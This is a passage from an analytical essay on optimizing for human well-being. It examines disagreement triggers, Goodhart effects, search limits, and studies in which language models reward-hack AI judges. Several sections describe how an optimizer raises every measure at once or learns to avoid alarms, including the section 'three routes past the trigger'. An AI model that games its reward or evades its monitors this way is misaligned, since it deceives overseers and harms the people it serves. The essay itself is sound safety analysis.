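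Guardrails also reverse the burden of proof, because a guardrail stops a change until there is evidence that it is acceptable, whereas a disagreement trigger lets the system continue unless there is evidence of a problem. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that failing to find a significant decline is not, strictly speaking, evidence that there isn't one. The same problem arises when a trigger has too little data to fire. For a new option that could do serious harm, a designer could first require each measure to pass a guardrail test on a small group of volunteers. The drug would pass all four tests, so at least one guardrail should come from an anchor, such as a medical examination.

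### Why an old threshold may stop working

A designer usually sets the threshold from past data, for example at the spread that only 5% of last year's harmless decisions exceeded. That threshold fits the options the system offered last year but may fit later ones less well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a proxy becomes less reliable as optimization moves the system away from the conditions where it worked.

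The corrections themselves can cause this. Suppose 16 of the original 20 failures make the measures disagree. Reviewers correct those 16, and the system learns from the corrections. If its next version also produces 20 failures, but only 4 make the measures disagree, detection falls from 80% to 20% even though nobody has changed the threshold.

Afrin and Shihab describe a similar problem with filters that discard cases on which judges disagree. Such a filter can remove difficult but honest cases and keep those where every judge is confidently wrong. They also prove limits on how far a search can be misled, and extend these limits to searches that adapt to earlier scores. The extension holds only if, given the search's history, the errors still average zero and stay within the same bounds. Repeated training can break this condition by moving the system towards options where the calibration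 fails.

A moving baseline can hide gradual disagreement. Suppose the system recalculates each person's baseline every month, and optimization raises the choice to continue by 0.3 standard deviations a month while the other three measures stay the same. Each month's spread is only 0.13, so the trigger, set at 1, never fires. But after a year the choice to continue has risen by 3.6 standard deviations relative to the others, and the spread measured from the original baseline would be about 1.56. The designer can avoid this by also comparing each person with a fixed baseline from before optimization began.

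### How much anchored evidence a guarantee needs

Ideally, the designer would have a guarantee that the measures can't overrate the chosen option by more than some amount. Afrin and Shihab devised a certificate of this kind, based on their method of using two independent anchors to estimate the variance of the error in the judges' average. They apply the method to pairs of answers to the same question, because subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes any offset the two share.

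Because a small sample could give a misleadingly low estimate, they add a safety margin. When all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the required confidence is 97.5%, the margin is

4 × √(ln 40 / (2 × number of pairs)).

They tried this on school maths problems, with an exact check of the answer as one anchor and a separate reward model as the other. With 80 pairs, the margin was about 0.61, while the median estimate of the variance was only 0.017. The certificate was valid but uninformative in all 855 combinations of judges, scoring rule and amount of search, because it guaranteed only that the error would be no larger than the largest possible on the scale.

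The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so making it 36 times smaller takes about 1,300 times as many pairs. Afrin and Shihab estimate that getting a margin as small as the variance would take about 100,000 pairs.

A computer can easily check about 200,000 answers to maths problems. For that many well-being outcomes, the designer would need two independent assessments of each, such as an interview and a medical examination some months later. Pairs are also harder to form, because one person can't take the drug and receive steady help at the same time. The certificate covers only options that come from the same source as the tested pairs, so the designer might have to collect new pairs after retraining the system.

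Telling a good trigger from a poor one takes far fewer known failures than measuring its detection rate precisely. Among 20 known failures, a trigger that detects 80% would catch about 16 and one that detects 30% would catch about 6, so the designer would rarely confuse the two. If 2% of decisions are failures, the designer would have to check about 1,000 decisions against an anchor to find 20. Those decisions have to come from the current version of the system, since its failures may no longer resemble the ones the designer used to set the threshold.

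## Whether an optimizer can raise every measure at once

A threshold goes out of date when the optimizer changes which failures occur. The worst change would be a shift towards options like the drug, which raise every measure together and never fire the trigger. The argument for expecting that shift has three premises:

- Reachability: the system can reach some option that scores high on every measure and is bad for the person.
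- Selection: the system looks for options with high scores.
- Silence: the trigger does not penalize that option.

It concludes that a system that searches enough will tend to choose such an option, even with no information about the trigger. This also requires the harmful option to outscore the best helpful one, which the premises don't establish. If steady help scored 4 on every measure instead of about 1, a system choosing by score alone would choose it over the drug.

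### Whether such options are within reach

The evidence on whether an optimizer can raise every measure at once comes from AI judges rather than measures of happiness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained language models on school maths problems, using the models' own verdicts as the reward. The judge saw each proposed answer but not the correct answer. During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled other judges, with a strict panel from three model families accepting 55% of them.

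Zhou suppressed the models' usual reasoning, which probably left more wrong answers to exploit. The pass rate can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong, which is 80 percentage points here. Similarly, a well-being system has little to exploit if nearly everything it can offer is good for people.

The quality of the judge matters too. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models against several judges, in 12 combinations. Judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. With one weak judge, the smaller model's acceptance rate went from 68% to 100% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With the strongest judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy ended where it began. Even that judge made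 simple mistakes, such as accepting a solution from the larger model that was correct until the last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be harder to fool, though 12 combinations give only a rough estimate of the relationship. For well-being, improving a poor measure may therefore help as much as adding another.

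A flaw in a measure also matters only if the system sometimes produces something that exploits it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which flaws a model will exploit from each flaw's "exposure" before training, which reflects how often the model already makes the error and how often the judge accepts it. In one check, the researchers built a judge that accepted every answer that lacked the usual box around it. The model began to exploit this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A well-being system that only chooses songs may never come across anything like the drug, but one that can suggest medicines or change how it talks to people has many more ways to do so.

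### How much error search can add

Afrin and Shihab calculate a limit on the regressional effect, the lucky error that comes with picking the highest score. If a system examines *K* options, and the error in the measures' mean has variance *v*, then the chosen option's score exceeds its true effect on average by at most

√(2*v* log *K*),

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that errors average zero and that large ones are no more common than under a bell curve with variance *v*. The proof is short:

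1. The chosen option's error can't be larger than the largest error among the *K* options.
2. For any positive number λ, e^(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(λ × error) over all the options, because that sum includes the largest.
3. Under the assumption about large errors, each term in the sum averages at most e^(λ²*v*/2), so the whole sum averages at most *K* times that.
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ, the largest error averages at most (log *K*)/λ + λ*v*/2.
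5. This is smallest when λ = √(2 log *K* / *v*), which gives the formula.

With four measures whose errors each have a variance of 1, *v* is 0.25 if the errors are independent and 0.925 if they have a correlation of 0.9. The limits are then:

| Options examined | *v* = 0.25 | *v* = 0.925 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.32 | 2.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 3.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.63 | 5.06 |

Increasing the number of options from 32 to a million doubles the limit. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 nearly doubles it, so shared error can matter almost as much as searching about 30,000 times as many options.

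The average overstatement is usually well below the limit, because part of a high score is real. Suppose the true effects also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, and the system examines 32 options. The chosen option's error then averages about 0.46 at the lower variance and 1.38 at the higher one. Its true effect averages 1.85 and 1.49 respectively, compared with 2.07 for the option with the largest true effect. Search still helps people in both cases, though the scores overstate the benefit. Ordinary bell-curve error therefore doesn't lead to options like the drug, so the argument depends on errors of another kind.

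Afrin and Shihab also tested panels of real reward models and found that, as expected, error grew with the number of candidates. With one reward model, the largest error among the candidates averaged 0.23 for 2 candidates and 1.16 for 32. Another test used answers from two language models. Going from one reward model to four reduced how much the chosen answer's quality was overstated, from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. These figures are rough because the tests used another reward model as the standard of quality, and the panels differed in membership as well as size.

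A better-controlled test used all 31 possible panels of five judges on the same maths answers, with the correct solutions as the standard. Compared with single judges, the five-judge panel raised the share of problems with a correct chosen answer by 0.028, or about three problems in 120. It also cut overstatement by 0.107. The researchers then compared six ways of combining the five scores on 120 test problems, with 32 candidate answers to each:

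| Rule for choosing an answer | Problems solved out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE, a method that models errors the judges share | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on how the errors vary together | 13 |

A perfect chooser would have solved 44 problems. No rule clearly beat the plain mean, and the three with the highest totals solved only one more problem than it did. But the test was too small to rule out a useful difference. It also covered only school maths, and all the answers came from one 360-million-parameter model, which got only 3% of its attempts right.

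### When large errors are too common

The search limit fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a score is the sum of a true effect and an independent error, and the target is a total of 10. If both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that both exceed 5 is about ten billion times the chance that one particular value exceeds 10. A high total therefore usually comes partly from the true effect. If each value instead has a 1/*x*² chance of exceeding *x*, the chance that both exceed 5 is 0.16%, while the chance that one particular value exceeds 10 is 1%. A high total then usually comes from one extreme value, which may be the error.

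*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if the error is independent of the true effect and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the system demands higher scores, the true effect of the options it finds falls back to the average for unselected options. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true effect has no upper limit, the true effect keeps rising instead.

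In the heavy-tailed case, search is useless but not harmful. It does harm only when large errors go with low true effects, as they do for the drug. Light tails don't guarantee that search is safe if the error depends on the true effect. Suppose the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 for options with true effects between −1 and 1, and is zero for all other options. A very high score is then far more likely to come from an ordinary option with a large error than from an excellent one, so harder search almost never finds a true effect above 1.

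A designer who knows only the variance of the errors can underestimate the overstatement. Suppose 999 options in 1,000 have no true effect and an error variance of 0.25 in the mean, and the remaining one is the drug, with a shared error of 4. The overall variance is only about 0.27. For a search of 1,000 options, the formula gives a limit of about 1.9, but the overstatement would average more than 3. Large errors are much more common here than under a bell curve with the same variance, although the distribution isn't heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

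Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it. Kwa and colleagues also point out that a score with fixed upper and lower limits prevents the extreme case. Mood ratings from 1 to 10 have such limits, but the drug could still get its full score with a ceiling of 3 standard deviations on each measure.

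### Whether the trigger stays silent

The drug doesn't set off the trigger because the four scores are identical, and no calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error they share. In many other failures, the measures don't all share the same error, and optimization can make them disagree more often. In *Helping or Herding?*, researchers at Google trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by pretraining five models and fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but when a language model was trained against one of them, their rankings of its outputs diverged, especially between reward models with different pretraining. A disagreement check could detect that kind of drift.

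Averaging several reward models also reduced reward hacking. A system used reward models to pick the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared each pick with the original model's summary. The larger model scored the pick higher 85.3% of the time when the system used single reward models, 87.3% when it averaged five with the same pretraining, and 90% when it averaged five with separate pretraining. Combining the scores more cautiously than with a plain average made little difference.

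But some flaws scored well with every reward model. The share of answers in list form rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50% after training for helpfulness. Training for quality made summaries twice as long, with more text copied from the original, while training for accuracy made them shorter and led them to leave out numbers. The researchers suggest that all the reward models made the same mistakes on text unlike their training data. A disagreement check would miss those mistakes even with the more diverse panel.

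Picking the highest-scoring option doesn't necessarily make an alarm more or less likely. If the errors are normally distributed with constant variance, the spread of the measures is independent of their mean, so the highest-scoring option triggers an alarm as often as any other. With four measures, error variances of 1 and a threshold of 1, an alarm goes off about 26% of the time if the errors are independent, but only about once in 100 million times if their correlation is 0.9. The alarm therefore almost never goes off when the errors are highly correlated, which is also when search adds more error.

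A shared error can also make an optimizer drop a good option. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with AI judges deciding which answers to reward. A strict majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. On new questions of this kind, the two trained models then said "I don't know" for 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. In similar runs with single judges, the models gave the right capital at least 90% of the time when the researchers blocked "I don't know", so they had not forgotten the answers. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss.

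These judges' mistakes about single answers hardly affected how they judged new questions, but a doubt about a whole category did carry over. Similarly, a well-being system might stop offering demanding therapies to anyone because all four measures underrated a few early cases. The system would then have no bad outcomes to flag, because the harm would consist of good outcomes that never happened.

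### Three routes past the trigger

The simplest way for an optimizer to raise every measure at once is to pick the highest-scoring of many options. Suppose again that one option in 1,000 is like the drug and outscores the rest. A system that examines 32 random options has a 3% chance of finding at least one like it. With 1,000 options the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The system doesn't need to know about the trigger, which only removes some of the drug's competitors.

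Training can also favour behaviour that avoids alarms if each alarm reduces the reward. Suppose the company again gives half of the total weight to the choice to continue, so that steady help scores 1, compulsive use 1.5 and the drug 3. Each alarm subtracts 2, so the reward for compulsive use falls to −0.5. Training multiplies each option's starting probability by e^(*s* × reward), where *s* is the amount of training, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

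| Amount of training (*s*) | Steady help | Compulsive use | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 94.6% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 24.7% | 0.001% | 75.3% |

The penalty removes compulsive use and, because only compulsive use triggers alarms, nearly all the alarms that might have led someone to investigate. Meanwhile, harmful decisions rise from about 2% to 75%. Without the penalty, the drug's share would still reach 73%, but alarms would rise from 2% to 3.6% of decisions. Zhou found a similar limit with AI judges, where training directly against the three-family panel did not eliminate the convincing wrong answers.

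The system can also act on a cause that all the measures share. Mood ratings, facial expressions, heart rate and choices all depend on the person's brain. If a single change there could raise all four, one option in 100 might do it. If an option instead had to exploit four unrelated flaws, with a 1% chance of exploiting each, only one in 100 million would exploit them all.

Raising every measure at once isn't always easy, because wanting can rise without liking. An action that raised only wanting would make the measures disagree, which would signal the optimizer to ask a person or stop. To avoid that, the optimizer has to choose an action that raises both, as having a few drinks might.

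A change in the brain that raises every measure can also be a real benefit, as with an effective treatment for depression, and then the trigger should not fire. The common cause can be outside the person, too. If one computer program processes all four readings, a fault in it can raise every score while the person's life stays the same.

### Keeping a measure out of training

One countermeasure is to keep one measure out of the reward and use it only for checking. The measures may still disagree, because an option that raises the measures used in training may not raise the one left out.

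*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this approach for language models. Every 20 training steps, the researchers score the model's answers to unfamiliar questions with two judges (the one that supplies the reward and a stronger one from another model family). They treat a change in the gap between the two scores during training as a warning sign, but ignore the gap's size because one judge may always be harsher.

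*SeekJudge* (2026) shows how much this can matter for AI agents that operate a computer. The researchers trained agents with three reward models, including their own, and compared each one's pass rate with that of a rule-based check. These are the average changes over 75 training steps, in percentage points:

| Reward model | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise under the rule-based check | Rise the check did not confirm |
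|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

CUAJudge's scores rose the most, but the check did not confirm five-sixths of that rise. OS-Themis was the strictest reward model. Its pass rate was 16.9 points below the check's at the start and 13.9 points below at the end. A designer who looked only at the size of that gap might have rejected OS-Themis, even though its rise came closest to the check's.

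A separate measure fails if it shares the error, as the other judges did on more than half of Zhou's convincing wrong answers. A company can also optimize it by accident, for example by training 32 versions of its system and releasing the one that scores best on the measure. If the measure's error has a variance of 1, the winner's score could overstate its quality by up to 2.63 on average. The company can reduce this problem by using the measure to reject bad versions rather than rank good ones, and by testing the chosen version on new people.

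### Anchors and delayed follow-up

An anchor that works by a different mechanism may weaken the reachability premise, because a harmful option must then look good on the anchor as well as on the four measures, and fewer options may do so. In Zhou's results, changing the mechanism mattered more than adding judges. Stronger judges and instructions to recompute the answer did not solve the problem, because the judges still responded to how plausible an answer looked. A check designed to avoid that influence accepted no wrong answers throughout training, even when it supplied the reward.

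For well-being, the anchor might be a blood test, a bank statement or an interview with someone who knows the person. None of these covers everything that matters. A blood test could detect the drug's damage to the liver but not a damaged friendship. Anchors also cost money and intrude on privacy, so a designer may use them too rarely to catch an uncommon failure. If the system is rewarded for good results on the anchor, it may learn to produce those results too.

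Delayed follow-up also makes it harder for an optimizer to find an option that raises every measure, because an option that feels good today may score badly in three months. It would help with compulsive use and with a drug whose benefits fade. Its main weakness is that people can suffer harm before the first results arrive. If 100 people a day start taking the drug and each has an interview after 90 days, about 9,000 people will have taken it before the designer sees any results.

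A survey can also undercount harm if the people harmed are harder to reach. Suppose 40 of 100 users are harmed, and the interviewer can reach only half of those 40 but all of the others. The interviewer would find harm in 20 of 80 people, or 25%, when the true figure is 40%. Waiting longer before the interview doesn't help if the drug still affects how people feel at the time, or if someone who has spent two years in the experience machine no longer wants anything else. The designer can track people who drop out and ask about parts of life that the drug would not improve, such as work and relationships.

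### Limits on search

The designer can also weaken the selection premise by letting the system examine fewer options, which protects better against rare disasters than against ordinary bell-curve errors. Cutting the search from 1,000 options to 32 reduces the limit for those errors by only 29%. But if one option in 1,000 is like the drug, the same cut lowers the chance of finding one from 63% to 3%.

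That protection weakens as the system makes more decisions. If it examines 32 new options for each of 1,000 people, it will find the drug for about 31 of them. It may then store the result and offer the drug to everyone else, so the designer has to limit both the size of each search and what the system carries over from one person to the next.

Developers of language models often limit training by penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's behaviour has moved from where it started. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. For example, suppose the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*². Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 100 adds at least 10 to the average score through error alone, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. Raising the chance of an error above a million from one in a trillion to one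 in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015, so the penalty almost disappears.

Quantilization handles this case better. With a fraction *q* of 0.1, an action's probability could rise from one in a million to at most one in 100,000, whatever its score.

### Keeping alarms out of the reward

If alarms don't affect the reward, training gives the system no direct incentive to learn to avoid them. But this doesn't address plain selection or a common cause. In the training example, the drug still took over when alarms carried no penalty. The only benefit was that alarms became more frequent instead of disappearing.

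Removing the explicit penalty may also leave a hidden one. Suppose the trigger blocks compulsive use before it reaches the user, so the system gets no reward for that attempt. It would have received a reward of 1 for steady help, so training still discourages whatever sets off the trigger. Giving it the full 1.5 would be worse, because that would teach it to offer compulsive use. Leaving blocked cases out of training is closer to neutral, but the system then learns only from cases the trigger didn't block, including any in which it offered the drug.

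Managers can also restore the incentive to avoid alarms by keeping the version of a system that raises the fewest, even if alarms are never part of the reward.
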